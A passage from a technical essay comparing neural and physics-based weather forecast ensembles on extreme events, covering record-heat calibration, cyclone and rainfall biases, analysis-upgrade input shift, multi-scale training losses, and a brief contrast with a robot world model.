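*Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 73 peer-reviewed studies. Neural models mostly did better than physics-based ones on temperature extremes and the tracks of tropical cyclones. Results for extreme precipitation were mixed, and physics-based models tended to predict the intensity of events better. Physics-based models also did better on record-breaking events, whose frequency and size the neural models underestimated.

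Wessel and colleagues object that most such studies tested single forecasts from models trained on squared error. Suppose the local record is 40°C and tomorrow's temperature is equally likely to be 36°C or 42°C. A model trained on squared error does best by forecasting the average, 39°C, which is below the record even though there is a 50% chance of breaking it. A single run of a physics-based model might show 42°C, but that doesn't mean the model has better information about the risk.

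Researchers compared ensemble forecasts of record heat over land in 2022. The post-processed IFS ensemble includes a statistical correction based on its errors in 2018 and 2019.

| Measure | FGN | GenCast | IFS, post-processed | IFS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score for records, 3 days ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | – |
| Records observed per record predicted, 3 days ahead | 0.97 | about 0.95 | 0.72 | 1.48 |
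| Records hotter than every member, 12 hours to 5 days ahead | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

The second row is the best evidence of calibration because its cases were not selected by outcome. The neural ensembles predicted about as many records as occurred, while the IFS ensemble predicted too few. The neural ensembles' advantage was smaller at 5,778 weather stations, where 50% to 52% of records exceeded every member of the neural ensembles and 62% to 63% exceeded every member of the IFS ensemble.

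The ranking depends partly on which dataset is used as ground truth. ECMWF's operational analysis contained 795,818 local heat records for 2022 and ERA5 contained 622,799, but only 317,268 appeared in both. When evaluated against ERA5, the IFS ensemble had better Brier scores for records than the operational neural models at some lead times.

These results are also weak evidence about extrapolation. A record was any temperature above the 1979–2017 maximum for its grid cell, month and hour. The network behind GenCast's 2022 forecasts was also trained on data from 2018 to 2021, which may have included higher temperatures in the same place. Wessel and colleagues accept that neural models may have limits beyond their training data, and their study covers only one year and one variable.

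Tropical cyclones are a harder test. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) reports that, for about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, FGN gave a higher probability density to the observed storm positions than the IFS ensemble did. FGN also located the strongest winds better. But both FGN and GenCast underestimated peak winds, and rank histograms showed calibration errors. Further training on operational analyses had not removed the wind bias, possibly because most of the training data still came from ERA5, which also underestimates peak winds.

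Forecasts of heavy rain show a similar weakness. When Storm Hans brought up to 446 mm of rain in 24 hours to the southern Alps in April 2025, both ECMWF ensembles gave early signs of an extreme event, but AIFS ENS underestimated the rainfall by more than the IFS ensemble did. Lang and Magnusson point to its coarser grid, which has about 30 km between points, compared with 9 km for the IFS. Two weeks later, AIFS ENS predicted a French heatwave better than the IFS ensemble.

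### A changing climate and a changing analysis

Global warming makes the training data less representative, since records are now broken much more often than they would be in a stable climate. Messori and colleagues call the evidence on whether neural models can extrapolate to record-breaking events comparatively scarce. Models also sometimes fail when weather patterns are unusual, even without record values. One model in their review predicted Eurasian cold spells three to four weeks ahead but did worse when the circulation had few precedents in its training data.

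In 2026 a software upgrade improved the method ECMWF uses to produce its analyses. This shifted the distribution of AIFS's inputs, although the atmosphere itself had not changed. ECMWF (2026) describes the new analysis as more accurate, yet AIFS forecasts that started from it became significantly worse. *Implementation of AIFS v2*, by Clare, Hahner and colleagues, reports that errors in temperature near the ground rose by up to 20% for the first version of AIFS.

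ECMWF fixed this by training version 2 further on about five and a half months of the new analyses. A small loss of accuracy remained for Arctic temperatures, probably because those months included little winter sea ice.

### Small-scale structure and dependence between places

The CRPS at each location does not measure dependence between locations, just as the CRPS at each step does not measure dependence between steps. Suppose the temperature error has a standard deviation of 2°C and is the same in all 100 grid cells of a region. An ensemble with independent errors in each cell can have the right spread in every cell, but its spread for the regional average is only 0.2°C when it should be 2°C.

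Alet and colleagues acknowledge that their training score cannot guarantee correct dependence. They suggest that FGN learns it anyway because all the variation at one step comes from the same 32 numbers, which act on the whole globe. For averages over regions of different sizes, FGN's CRPS was 8.7% better than GenCast's. However, some humidity forecasts contained faint honeycomb patterns that matched the network's internal mesh. One of the trained networks also produced unstable rollouts. The developers noticed this in validation and fixed it by retraining the network from a different random start.

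ECMWF had to deal with small-scale noise that grew during rollouts. In the first version of AIFS ENS, the network predicted each new state as a change from a blurred copy of the previous one, so leftover fine detail could not build up. Version 2 instead uses a loss from Lang, Leutbecher and Maciel (2025), in *A multi-scale loss formulation for learning a probabilistic model with proper score optimisation*. It splits each field z into a smoothed part Dz and the remainder z − Dz, and adds the scores of both:

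loss = CRPS(Dz) + CRPS(z − Dz).

In the 100-cell example, the score for the smoothed part would penalise the ensemble with independent errors. *On the sensitivity of machine-learned probabilistic weather forecast models to scale-aware scoring* generalises this to any number of scales. Clare and colleagues report that the changes in version 2 reduced artefacts and improved structure at different scales.

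Long rollouts remain difficult. ECMWF's *Known AIFS ENS forecasting issues* lists unphysical patterns beyond ten days, mainly over high ground. A user who ran six-week forecasts with the first version reported large errors over Tibet and the Andes in *Inference with AIFS-ENS v.1 on S2S Timescales*, a post on ECMWF's forum. Lang and colleagues had found that six-week forecasts were stable, but with a coarser version of the model. ECMWF now has a separate experimental model for this range, which it presented in *AIFS-SUBS* on 4 December 2026.

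### Forecasts without actions

The weather record shows that a neural dynamics model can have good average calibration over dozens of steps, given decades of data and constant checks. The quadruped's world model was tested on ten 20-second episodes. Weather forecasters also start every run from a fresh analysis and can check every forecast against what happened, whereas a robot observes the outcome only of the plan it carries out.

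A weather model has no actions, and a forecast does not change the weather, so there is no policy-induced shift. The model's errors today are a fair guide to its errors tomorrow unless the climate or the analysis changes. The 2026 upgrade shows how much changing the inputs can affect even a well-tested model, and ECMWF had months of new data to correct the model before release.

The calibration results are measurements and carry no finite-sample guarantee. Most of them treat each lead time separately, so they do not show how often the weather stays inside the intervals at all 60 steps.
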